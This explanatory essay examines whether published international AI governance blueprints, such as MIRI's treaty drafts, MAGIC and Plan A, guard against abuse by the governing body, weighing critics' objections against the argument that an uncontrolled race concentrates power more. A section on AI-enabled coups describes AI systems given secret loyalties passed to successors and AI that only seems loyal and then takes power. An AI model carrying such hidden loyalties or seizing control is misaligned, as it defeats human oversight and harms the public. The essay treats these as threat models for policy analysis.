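# Do published plans for international AI governance neglect abuse by the governing body itself?

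## What the blueprints propose and what abuse of their powers would mean

International governance of artificial intelligence covers the rules, agreements and institutions through which states try to manage AI across borders. So far it has consisted largely of principles and voluntary commitments, such as the OECD's 2019 AI Principles and the 2023 code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima process. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have published more ambitious blueprints, including draft treaties and agency designs, that would cap, halt or centralise the development of the most advanced AI. Most of these researchers and groups fear that someone will build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. None of the blueprints binds any state.

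Depending on the blueprint, the governing body that enforces these rules is a council of states, an agency with inspectors, a technical secretariat, or some mixture. The drafters worry mainly that a state, or a firm within it, will break the rules. Critics think the drafters have given too little thought to abuse by the governing body, meaning use of its powers beyond or against their purpose, whether by its own staff or by member states acting through it.

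### The blueprints

Many proposed AI institutions would have little power to abuse. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts 49 proposals for new bodies into seven models. One is a scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which publishes assessments and can't coerce anyone. The worry about abuse applies mainly to two other models: bodies that enforce restrictions, and bodies that carry out joint research and might end up holding very capable AI themselves.

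The larger group of texts would cap or halt AI development. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a draft treaty that would ban AI systems above a fixed amount of computation and leaves the enforcing agency to later negotiation. The campaign group PauseAI published a proposal in 2024. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and Newport, 2024) is a three-phase plan that starts with national laws meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then adds international institutions to keep the arrangement stable. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the earlier proposals and recommends a milder, conditional treaty, under which a network of government AI safety institutes would oversee audits of large models and could pause development when the risk looked unacceptable.

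The two most detailed drafts in this group come from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (September 2025), on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency open to all states. The later draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), replaces the agency with a coalition led by the United States and China. This later text is still current. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents it to general readers, and Scher and colleagues published it in conference proceedings in July 2026.

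Other blueprints would create a joint AI project. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single secure facility to develop advanced AI and a moratorium on its development everywhere else. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at about human level across a wide range of tasks. Cass-Beggs and colleagues, in their *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), sketched a system graded by risk, with no international rules for low-risk AI, licences for riskier systems, a joint laboratory as the only place for very risky ones, and a prohibition on extreme risks until adequate safety measures exist. The research organisation Forethought modelled its proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, on Intelsat, the international consortium that built the first global satellite network. The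 proposal is unusual in naming abuse of power as a design problem from the start. Forethought argues that most of the gains come from a project that has a monopoly on AGI and also makes it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship.

The two groups overlap. The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), which Tolga Bilge proposed in 2023, provides for both a joint laboratory and an outright ban at a higher level.

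Finally, some calls for a ban name no institution at all. The best known is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. The signatories want development prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that they include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The statement was easy for such different people to sign because it was short, but it didn't specify who would enforce the ban. The policy writer Dean Ball complained about this at the time, writing that any working version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", a remark Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For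 Now*.

### Why the plans rest on chips and computation

Developers train a modern AI system by having computers repeatedly adjust billions of internal numbers until the system performs well. The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic calculations, it uses. More FLOP tends to produce a more capable model. Regulators would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so most drafters use FLOP as a stand-in.

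Computation is also a practical target for regulation because it needs hardware. An algorithm fits on a memory stick, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and use a lot of power. Few companies can make these chips. Scher and colleagues point out that NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and that one firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for advanced production. An inspector who tracks the chips from the factory can therefore know where large training runs are possible.

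Blueprints differ widely on where to set the limit. The figures for TAISC and PauseAI come from the review by Scholefield and colleagues.

| Blueprint | Training limit (FLOP) | Consequence above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^21 | Safeguards and regulation |
| | 10^24 | Prohibition |
| TAISC | 10^23 | Joint laboratory only |
| | 2.5 × 10^25 | Prohibition for everyone |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | 10^24 | MAGIC only |
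| PauseAI | 10^25 | Development depends on safety evaluations |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | Prior approval and monitoring |
| | 10^24 | Prohibition |

A ban at 10^24 FLOP would be far stricter than the European Union's AI Act, which presumes systemic risk above 10^25, or President Biden's 2023 executive order, which imposed reporting duties above 10^26. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025, so Scher and colleagues added a separate limit of 10^23 on further training of older models.

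Their chip limit, which follows from the FLOP limits, would let anyone keep up to 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, or the equivalent, without monitoring. One H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second at its peak. At half their peak speed, sixteen perform about 1.6 × 10^16 per second, so they would take roughly a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10^24. A hobbyist or a small laboratory could therefore cross the monitoring threshold, but hardly the prohibition threshold.

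The method's weakness is that the same amount of computation produces more capability every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^22 FLOP would, in a little over four years, match the performance of a 10^24 FLOP run today. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower their threshold over time to account for this. The problem expands the powers open to abuse, because a fixed number in a treaty would soon be useless and someone must hold a standing power to change the rules. The drafters who take algorithmic progress most seriously also want to restrict the research that causes it.

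### The powers of a governing body

The November 2025 draft would give the coalition's technical body broad control over AI training. Before any training run above 10^22 FLOP, a state would report its plan to the body, hand over the code and give the body's staff supervised access to the data. Training could start only after inspectors approved it in writing, and could use only techniques on an approved list. The body could later order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

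To track chips, states would have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into facilities that they declare to the technical body. They would update a register of the chips at least every 90 days and need approval before moving any. Owners could keep their hardware, but under continuous monitoring by inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements or devices on the chips. Some of those devices could allow remote shutdown. If monitoring could not rule out forbidden uses, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

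If a secret site is suspected, the host state must allow a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit, within 24 hours. This procedure draws on a similar one in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Controls on research affect individual people more directly than the other powers. Officials would decide which work on general-purpose AI, distributed training and chip design is banned and which may continue under monitoring. To verify the bans, they could interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors inside organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this feasible. They would exempt specific applications such as drug discovery, but the governing body would judge whether a method for a medical model also advances general AI.

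Punishments range from extra monitoring and the surrender of hardware to economic sanctions. The draft also allows harsher measures, which MIRI calls Protective Actions: sabotage, seizure or military force to stop the development of superintelligence. Individual states would carry these out, and could do so against countries that never joined.

A joint project would also possess the technology itself. MAGIC's staff would experiment with systems that nobody else could lawfully build, inside what Hausenloy and colleagues describe as one of the most secure facilities on Earth. The staff could therefore misuse advanced AI directly, whereas an inspectorate that abuses its powers can obstruct other people's work or expose their secrets.

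### Four kinds of abuse

The drafters know these powers carry risks. Scher and colleagues write that parts of their own agreement "could be misused for authoritarian abuse", though they think the present course is more dangerous. "Abuse" covers several things, and a rule that prevents one may do nothing to prevent another.

The most familiar kind of abuse is misconduct by staff, such as an inspector copying a company's training code and selling it to a competitor. Ordinary administrative tools such as access logs, audits and dismissal address this fairly well if someone outside the inspector's chain of command can use them.

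Dominant states can also use the body against others. A powerful member could withhold approval for a rival country's training run while its own firms worked under exemptions. Disciplining staff would not prevent this, because they would be following lawful instructions.

An agency could also expand its mandate beyond its purpose. One founded to prevent superintelligence might keep lowering its limits until even routine software that posed no such danger needed a licence. This kind of abuse is the hardest to recognise from outside, because drafters want the limits to fall as algorithms improve. A reduction from 10^24 to 10^22, for example, could be a justified update or an attempt to gain power, and the agency itself would hold most of the technical evidence needed to tell which.

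Wrongful enforcement against the innocent fits the word "abuse" least well, because it may begin with an honest mistake. Inspectors might misread a weather bureau's calculations as a secret training run and order its computers shut down. The harm is much the same whether the inspectors were careless, biased or unlucky, and it becomes an abuse in the full sense if the body can refuse to review the decision. The MIRI drafts increase the danger because they include a presumption that unauthorised development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence.

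### How to compare the drafts

A check is a rule that lets someone block, review, reverse or punish what the governing body does. Good intentions in a preamble do not count, and neither does a duty on staff to be careful if nobody can enforce it. Five questions bring out what a blueprint actually contains:

1. Who appoints and removes the head of the body?
2. Who can overrule one of its decisions?
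3. Who outside the council can complain or appeal?
4. What must the body publish or submit to audit?
5. What limits the use of force, or of any AI that the body holds?

The answers should be judged against the four kinds of abuse. A veto for each great power, for example, is a strong answer to the question about overruling decisions, and it can stop a secretariat that exceeds its mandate. But it also lets those powers shield themselves and obstruct others, and it does nothing for a small country or a wrongly accused laboratory. They need recourse, the ability to contest a finding or an order that affects them, which is why the question about complaints covers people outside the council.

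Critics and defenders disagree on three points. The first is whether the drafts really lack such checks, which is a matter of reading them closely. The second is whether the lack matters much. Defenders argue that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would give far fewer people far more power than any agency would have, so even a poorly supervised body might be the safer choice. The third is whether stronger checks would make enforcement ineffective. If an accused developer could keep training during an appeal, the body might win its case after the dangerous system already existed.

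## The critics' case: the drafts watch states and not the agency

Criticism of the blueprints is scattered across blog posts, commentaries and one long debate, and the critics don't all agree with one another. In its strongest form the argument runs like this:

1. The governing body would hold very large powers for a long time.
2. People and governments that hold such powers tend to misuse them.
3. The drafts spend most of their detail on catching states that cheat.
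4. The design therefore leaves a grave risk open, because the body itself, or the states that run it, could do the damage.

How long the agency holds its powers matters as much as how large they are. *A Narrow Path* plans for 20 years without superintelligence. Plan A, a newer blueprint from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, would delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The United States will hold at least three presidential elections before then. The officials who negotiate a treaty can't choose who will run its agency fifteen years later, so they need rules that still work when the people in charge are bad.

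The claim about detail also has some support. The fifteen-article agreement that MIRI summarises opens by forbidding signatories to develop superintelligence or to let anyone in their jurisdiction work towards it. Signatories must also "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban on countries outside the agreement. MIRI modelled this article on the first article of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and every duty in it falls on a state. Aaron Scher, one of the drafters, explains the priority in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* He says that a country wants to be sure no other party is secretly building superintelligence, and won't take the others at their word. Scher compares this to the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow checked each other's nuclear cuts. Those two powers were roughly equal and did the inspecting themselves,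 so neither had an independent agency to fear. Most members of a worldwide AI treaty would be inspected far more than they inspected anyone else.

### A ban needs someone to decide when it ends

The best-known objection came from Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and is now a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. He was responding to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which had 71,390 signatures by July 2026.

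The Statement would lift its ban on superintelligence once scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Ball thinks nobody could establish that by reasoning alone. Researchers would have to build at least large parts of such a system and test it in confinement, and they would need special permission because the ban would stop everyone else. A working ban therefore requires a "sanctioned venue and institution", as Ball writes in a post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*. A consortium of governments would control the institution, and governments already have armies and police. Ball called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

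In the exchange that followed, which Mowshowitz records, Ball said he would not have objected to a statement reading "we shouldn't do this ever." This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement and had thought the "until" clause was a concession to people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would have kept quiet. Ball's position is still coherent, because a conditional ban needs somebody to do the dangerous research and somebody to judge the results, in addition to the enforcers that a permanent ban would need.

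This criticism describes the proposed joint projects almost exactly. MAGIC, the proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues, is explicitly a sanctioned venue with a monopoly. The MIRI drafts forbid large training runs to everyone, so they would create no privileged builder while the halt lasts. The problem returns when the halt ends, because whoever decides that the science is ready also has great influence over who builds first. The Statement does not specify who would judge whether its two conditions for lifting the ban, scientific consensus and public buy-in, have been met. One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the second condition. If none has, the power to keep the ban in place could last indefinitely.

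Mowshowitz quotes Ball's camp as warning of a "global organization with essentially unchecked power". The word "unchecked" is the weak point, because the Statement describes no organisation and so its text can't show whether one would have checks. Ball was predicting what governments would build, not describing something in the Statement.

### A statement of aims is not a blueprint

Ball's opponents answered quickly, and most denied that the Statement implied any particular institution. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that vague declarations of intent let people discover how many others share their concern, and that specific plans can follow. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued that campaigners were right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Kokotajlo said the Statement was "not an actual detailed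 policy proposal". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are much easier to put into practice, and that he and Tegmark disagree about what superintelligence is.

This argument works as a defence of the Statement, because movements often agree on a goal before they agree on how to achieve it. Ball accepted a comparison with the abolition of slavery up to a point. But the argument does not defend a draft treaty, whose purpose is to specify how the goal will be achieved. If drafters can already set a 120-day deadline for moving chips into declared facilities, it is hardly too early for them to decide who hears complaints.

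A commentator whom Mowshowitz identifies only as Simeon answered Ball differently. Simeon argued that societies ban unsafe technologies all the time without centralising power, and that Ball had imagined a needlessly bad design that could be made safer and less centralised. Mowshowitz also rejected the idea that the only choices are a race and an all-powerful world body.

This reply goes further, since it concerns institutions, but it relies on the example of national regulation. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refuses a drug, the company can go to court, Congress can change the law, and other countries can approve the drug anyway. An agreement to stop superintelligence everywhere has to remove the last of these options, because a single permissive country could defeat it. The other two don't exist at the international level unless a treaty creates them. The US-Chinese coalition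 in MIRI's later draft makes a runaway bureaucracy less likely than a central agency would, but it makes it easier for two governments to use the rules against everyone else.

### Whether a licence could stay narrow

Liron Shapira brought Max Tegmark and Dean Ball together for a debate in November 2025, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball repeated the earlier argument, now warning of a monopoly that might become "a global governmental cartel". He also expected a ban to cover useful systems. Many legal definitions of superintelligence might include an AI that solved the great open problems of mathematics and outdid every human programmer, but Ball didn't think such an AI was inherently dangerous.

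Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence and could work like drug or reactor licensing, where the company carries the burden of proof. He said that to get permission to start building a nuclear reactor, a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years, and it may choose any design that meets the standard. An "FDA for AI" could ask developers to show, for instance, that a model would not help terrorists make biological weapons and that they could keep it under control.

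Ball pointed out that Tegmark had replaced a ban with a licensing regime. AI is so general, Ball argued, that its regulator would need either a very narrow remit or enormous authority. Ball doubted that democratic politics would keep the remit narrow, because voters worry about jobs and established industries would like to block competitors. Those industries could use the licence "as a cudgel to prevent technological change". Ball cited the FDA itself as an example of rules that remain after their assumptions stop holding. It tests drugs for average effects across large populations, which suits personalised treatments badly, and the people who run expensive clinical trials have an interest in keeping the system as it is.

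Much of the objection depends on the agency's mandate, as Ball's thought experiment showed. He said that if the Supreme Court had to vote in public on whether each new leading model was likely to take over the world, he would oppose the law for other reasons but wouldn't worry about the outcome. But he thought a board of union representatives and other stakeholders, asked whether a model might harm the economy or eliminate jobs, might block a beneficial one. Tegmark agreed that this danger was real. He said that people had signed the Statement for very different reasons, including worries about losing military control, worries about unemployment, and religious objections. He offered to start with one light requirement: a good quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the US government.

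Ball's complaint is therefore partly about design. He worries much less about a body with one question to answer, known judges and a public vote than about a body with an open mandate. His remaining doubt is political, that the narrow body would turn into the broad one. This doubt is especially strong for limits on computation, which have to fall over time and so widen the body's reach. A court that votes on one fixed question has no comparable reason to keep expanding.

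Ball's largest fear was tyranny. He described a state in which a small group controls the tools of violence, a middle class lives off legal privileges, and a large underclass has little say. He thought many regulatory regimes, including licensing, would make this "substantially likelier". He explained little of how licensing would lead to that outcome, and he developed this claim much less than the one about captured regulators.

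The two men also started from very different estimates of the danger regulation is meant to prevent. Ball put the chance of AI taking control and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01 percent, a figure he later said he had made up on the spot, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 percent if nobody regulates. Someone with Ball's estimate will find almost any global agency too risky, while someone with Tegmark's will accept even a badly flawed one. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, Ball also worried about private power, citing dangerous "power imbalances" if AI companies grow to be worth $50 trillion.

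Some signatories accept part of the criticism. The host of The Cognitive Revolution, who signed the Statement, dislikes the idea of an FDA-style regulator for AI. Supporters keep using the FDA as their model, which seems to him to support Ball's point that the Statement will be hard to turn into workable policy.

### An outside authority for censors

An older version of the critique applies even to an agency without inspectors or a joint laboratory. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the researcher Anka Reuel proposed an International Agency for AI in *The Economist*. It would be neutral and non-profit, and would work with governments, companies, academics and "society at large". Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* attacks this plan from a libertarian position.

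The Reason Foundation mainly criticises a passage about misinformation, in which Marcus and Reuel suggested that the agency could convene experts on the problem and ask how governments might penalise its large-scale spread. The agency would not punish anyone itself, and the foundation argues that this would make it useful to a ruler who wants to silence critics. A president or prime minister could say that a neutral panel of international experts, not the government, had found the critics to be spreading falsehoods. The foundation also asks who would represent "society at large" and who would choose those representatives.

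The mechanism is plausible and easy to overlook, because people searching for abuse tend to look for coercive powers, and here a member state misuses the body's reputation. It applies only partly to the newer drafts, which cover chips and training runs, not the policing of speech. But a government that wanted to close a troublesome laboratory could use a technical finding in the same way, by presenting its own choice as an international obligation.

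Other parts of the commentary are weaker. It concludes that experts who receive power "will abuse that power sooner or later", and its chief example is the Disinformation Governance Board. The Biden administration disbanded that board shortly after proposing it, which makes it poor evidence that such powers escape control. The commentary also contrasts the proposed agency with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has member states, measurable goals and signatories that consent to inspection. The later treaty drafts are much closer to the IAEA on those points than Marcus and Reuel's plan was, so this objection is much weaker against them.

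### Chips, surveillance and Plan A

Plan A, which revived the argument in July 2026, would have the United States and China track the world's AI chips so closely that neither could cheat on a deal to slow development. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists ten main criticisms, including that controls on computation amount to an authoritarian or even totalitarian dystopia.

The most serious argument for that charge rests on a difference between AI chips and uranium. Uranium is used mainly for bombs and electricity, and inspectors can monitor it without monitoring the millions of people who use the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, so to learn whether someone is using them for a forbidden training run, an inspector has to learn something about what that person is computing. No known technique can separate the few dangerous uses from the rest while keeping the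 rest private. A regime that could see and control so much computing, set up while democracies are weakening, could help someone make their rule permanent. The objection is stronger for stricter controls, so a person can hold it and still accept export controls or identity checks on chip buyers.

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Under Plan A, chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with their governments and admit inspectors. Alexander, a psychiatrist, compares this to the rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax, which inconvenience doctors and patients but have not produced a police state. Individuals would not need a licence for a laptop, because training one leading model on consumer devices would take roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. Alexander guesses that the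 chip industry would move from about average to around the 95th percentile of American industries in how burdensome its rules are.

Alexander concedes that under Plan A, companies could no longer train new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that governments might have to tax consumer hardware for a while if production grew very fast. He asks the critics to name the particular harms they fear instead of a general "surveillance state". He also notes that the Trump administration imposed identity checks and security conditions on chip sales in January 2026, and says he saw none of Plan A's critics object.

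In Alexander's description, the chips would eventually carry software that lets either China or the United States halt their work at any time. The switch gives those two countries a mutual guarantee, but it would also let either of them shut down a national data centre in any other country that joins Plan A, perhaps during a trade dispute unrelated to AI. The comparison with Xanax doesn't address this risk, because a pharmaceutical company can take its regulator to court.

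Séb Krier, a critic who once worked for the UK government, objected to the people in charge more than to the monitoring. He wrote that under Plan A "a cadre of elites decides which research directions are permissible". The plan's supporters answered in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that regulators would ban only egregiously dangerous lines of research, and that the evidence for each ban would be public so that anyone could check their work. That is a better answer than a promise of good faith, because public evidence would make it harder to disguise a political decision as a technical one. But openness alone doesn't give an outsider who proves the regulators wrong a way to make them reverse the decision.

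*AI 2040*, a critical essay of July 2026 subtitled "Is it Actually a Deal?", separates reasons to expect that the plan would fail by its authors' own standards from reasons to expect that it would destroy things the critic values. The essay does welcome the plan's proposal to narrow the gap between the AI that company insiders use and the AI available to everyone else. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one of Plan A's authors complained of a prejudice that people in AI safety want to concentrate power for the greater good, then admitted that it "has some basis in reality", because various past proposals were basically like that. The author presents Plan A as an attempt to do better, but the admission, coming from someone inside the movement, still supports the critics' claim that earlier drafters gave this danger too little weight.

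### Who may contest a finding

Supporters of an international inspectorate also have reason to criticise the blueprints. One argued in July 2026 that discussion of an "IAEA for AI" mostly concerns what to monitor and how, and seldom who designs the system, who inspects, and who can contest the result. These are questions about power, because the inspector also influences what counts as a violation. Past arms-control agreements give some reason for concern, since their monitoring powers and reporting burdens tended to grow together while the ability to challenge findings grew more slowly.

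The wording of a treaty's procedures can mislead, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows. It placed the burden of inspection mainly on countries without nuclear weapons and left the nuclear powers' arsenals without comparable scrutiny. An AI treaty could repeat this pattern even if every country formally took part. Most members might get consultation rights and a way to file complaints, while the few countries that already own the computing power kept the real authority to inspect and to define compliance.

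Recourse for weaker members is a matter of fairness, but it also helps keep a regime together. India rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, built a bomb and gained standing by it. Countries that see an AI treaty as equally lopsided may conclude that they should do the same. That would be a mistake, since a nation can't protect itself from an uncontrolled superintelligence by building its own, but governments could still make it, and the treaty would suffer.

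This version of the criticism is the most useful for judging a draft, because a reader can check whether the text lets an inspected country or laboratory appeal a finding to someone other than the inspectors. But even with a generous right of appeal, great powers would still control the sanctions and the weapons, and a veto could still protect their allies.

### Too dangerous, or badly drafted?

These critics argue both that any body strong enough to stop superintelligence is too dangerous to create, and that the published drafts leave out safeguards a better draft could contain. People often switch between these claims, but the first assumes that no safeguard could restrain such a body, in which case leaving safeguards out of a draft is hardly an oversight. The second assumes that safeguards can work, which makes their absence a serious fault, but also a reason to rewrite the draft before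 giving up on a treaty.

Very little of the published criticism makes the second accusation. The Reason Foundation rejects the agency outright. Krier objects to a small group having the power to decide what research is permissible. Ball opposes both a sanctioned monopoly and preemptive licensing, though the Supreme Court example comes close to naming a safeguard. Only the complaint about recourse is clearly about something drafters left out and could add. None of these critics was responding to the text of a draft treaty. Ball was responding to a one-sentence statement, the Reason Foundation to a magazine article, and the July 2026 critics to either Plan A or the general idea of an inspectorate.

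On the web page of If Anyone Builds It, the people presenting MIRI's September 2025 text write "We are not policy experts" and call the treaty a sketch and a preliminary draft, so some of its gaps may be unfinished work. MIRI's general answer to the fear of authoritarianism is that racing ahead is more dangerous still. That addresses the objection that an agency would be worse than a race, but not the objection that the draft lacks checks on the agency, such as an appeals procedure.

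Adding safeguards to the text may not be enough, however. Alexander fears that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power, such as the ban on open-weight models, and drop the parts that spread it, such as the duty on companies to publish their algorithms. The same could happen to a treaty during negotiation. An appeals panel in a separate protocol could easily be dropped, but a clause that suspends the power to inspect until the panel is in place would be harder to remove unnoticed.

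## The reply that an uncontrolled race would concentrate power more

Scher and colleagues name the parts of their November 2025 agreement that governments could abuse: centralised AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. But they expect that without an agreement a private company, perhaps together with government agencies, will build superintelligence under minimal public oversight. If the company managed to align it, control would rest with "perhaps 1-10 individuals", and little would stop them from making their rule permanent. A halt would prevent this and give countries time to build institutions fit for such a technology.

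Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that an AI nobody can control would strip every state of its sovereignty, so all governments share an interest in prohibiting it. He says Britain should ban it at home and then assemble a coalition for a global ban. He doesn't discuss who would enforce the global ban or who would supervise the enforcers.

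A fair comparison needs estimates of how likely tyranny is with and without the regime, and how permanent it would be in each case.

### How a race could end in rule by a few people

Scher and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at one to ten people. The best support for the idea comes from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which considers AI that outperforms top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Forethought points out that even dictators depend on soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and any of them might refuse. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

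Advanced AI could end this dependence. During a crisis with a rival power, a president might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and so gain an army that never refuses an illegal order. An AI company's chief executive could secretly tell its systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to its successors. Eventually the armed forces would buy weapons designed by systems that are secretly loyal to one person.

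A small group could also keep the best AI to itself and use it to hack military systems or plan a takeover. Forethought expects fewer people to have access as training costs drive out competitors and AI replaces the researchers who now need to use the strongest models.

Power could also shift to a company without anyone planning it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of the AI that companies use internally, describes how governments might come to depend on a company's systems for critical strategic work. The company would gradually gain capabilities that states normally hold, such as advanced cyberweapons, without the democratic checks that normally come with them.

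Such rule could last because the ruler would no longer need allies. Forethought thinks coup leaders could replace even their closest supporters with AI and have it pursue their goals far into the future. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that no regime today can be sure its supporters will stay loyal, but AI systems with permanent values would remove that uncertainty. If the coup took place in the country that leads in AI, the coup leaders might also gain control of the rest of the world.

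Tom Davidson, who did much of the research for Forethought's report, put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), but called the number "very made up". Davidson multiplied two uncertain steps of about 40 percent each to get 16 percent, then wondered whether the estimate should be higher because companies and presidents offer separate routes to a coup. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson again gave 10 percent, this time for the next 30 years, compared with about 2 percent from existing political trends alone. These guesses are too rough for fine comparisons.

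Scott Alexander is more sceptical in *My AI Opinions*. He argues that a corporate coup would require a conspiracy among the chief executive, alignment researchers and security staff, and compares it to a hospital director persuading doctors to kill political enemies through fake medical errors. Forethought answers that AI could do the conspirators' work once it has replaced the staff. That is plausible, but it requires companies to automate so much that nobody independent checks the results. Davidson adds that a real military would use hundreds of different systems, and making all of them secretly obey one person might be too hard technically.

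Alexander finds a government coup scarier, though the American public would have many chances to notice and prevent it. Alexander also expects that, in a world of abundance, most dictators who are secure in power would have little reason to be brutal. The two sides therefore disagree about how bad the outcome would be as well as how likely it is.

### A worked comparison

Suppose that avoiding a permanent tyranny matters most. The probability of a permanent tyranny is the chance that a tyranny arises multiplied by the chance that it then becomes permanent. The figures in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

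| Case | Chance of tyranny | Chance it becomes permanent | Chance of permanent tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race without a regime | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Halt, weakly supervised body | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Same halt, but with tyranny as durable as after a race | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Halt, well-supervised body | 10% | 10% | 1% |

With these numbers, a weakly supervised halt doubles the chance of tyranny but is still safer than a race, because people are more likely to remove the tyrants. The advantage disappears if a quarter of the tyrannies under the halt become permanent. A defender of the regime therefore has to show that abuse under it would be easier to reverse, and can't rely only on abuse being less likely.

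There is good reason to think a halt would concentrate power less than an uncontrolled race. While the halt lasts, nobody has a superintelligence that could replace soldiers and officials. A corrupt inspectorate would still need human staff and the cooperation of governments, and either could turn against it. This is the best argument Scher and colleagues have, though they leave it implicit.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, some useful tools of repression already exist. Governments use AI for video surveillance, and developers are testing it for lie detection. Davidson thinks today's systems could already make democratic backsliding worse, though they couldn't give one person complete control. Second, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that better surveillance might also expose a group plotting a coup, so it could either help or hinder a seizure of power.

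The other weak point is the end of the halt. Scher and colleagues list "a globally-monitored AI development project" among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. The people running that project could acquire the power that the halt had kept from everyone. Scher and colleagues include progress on the problem of power concentration only as a further condition that leaders may want to require.

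Some opponents of a pause give much higher estimates of the risk of tyranny. The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a global pause probably can't achieve its goals, and that enforcing one would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. In the discussion of that essay, one opponent put the chance of tyranny at 30 to 40 percent if the effort to pause succeeded, and the risk of existential catastrophe from technical alignment failure at 1 to 2 percent. With a 35 percent chance of tyranny, a halt would do worse than the race in the table if more than one in seven such tyrannies became permanent.

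Another participant asked what kind of enforcement this opponent had in mind, since an international body with military powers is very different from an ordinary treaty under which several countries carry out inspections. The opponent mainly meant global governance and believed that a working halt would very likely need it. The 30 to 40 percent estimate therefore applies largely to one type of institution, and a better design could lower it.

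The halt might also fail. If it had a 50 percent chance of collapsing, and the race then resumed with its original risk, the chance of permanent tyranny in the second row would rise from 2 to 3.5 percent, still below the 5 percent for a race without a halt. But years of chip tracking and research controls could leave governments with tools that make the resumed race more dangerous. If those tools raised the resumed race's risk to 8 percent, the overall chance of permanent tyranny would be 5 percent, the same as without a halt.

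None of this includes extinction, MIRI's main reason for wanting a halt. Extinction also complicates the argument about tyranny, because a few people can rule through superintelligence only if they can control it. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to achieve that control. If they are right, a race is more likely to end with AI taking power from everyone, including its owners. Davidson describes a president who stages a coup with AI that only seems loyal and then loses power to it. So the warning about one to ten people applies mainly if alignment goes better than MIRI expects. It gives people who are optimistic about alignment a separate reason to support a halt.

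### A flawed regime, a better one and none

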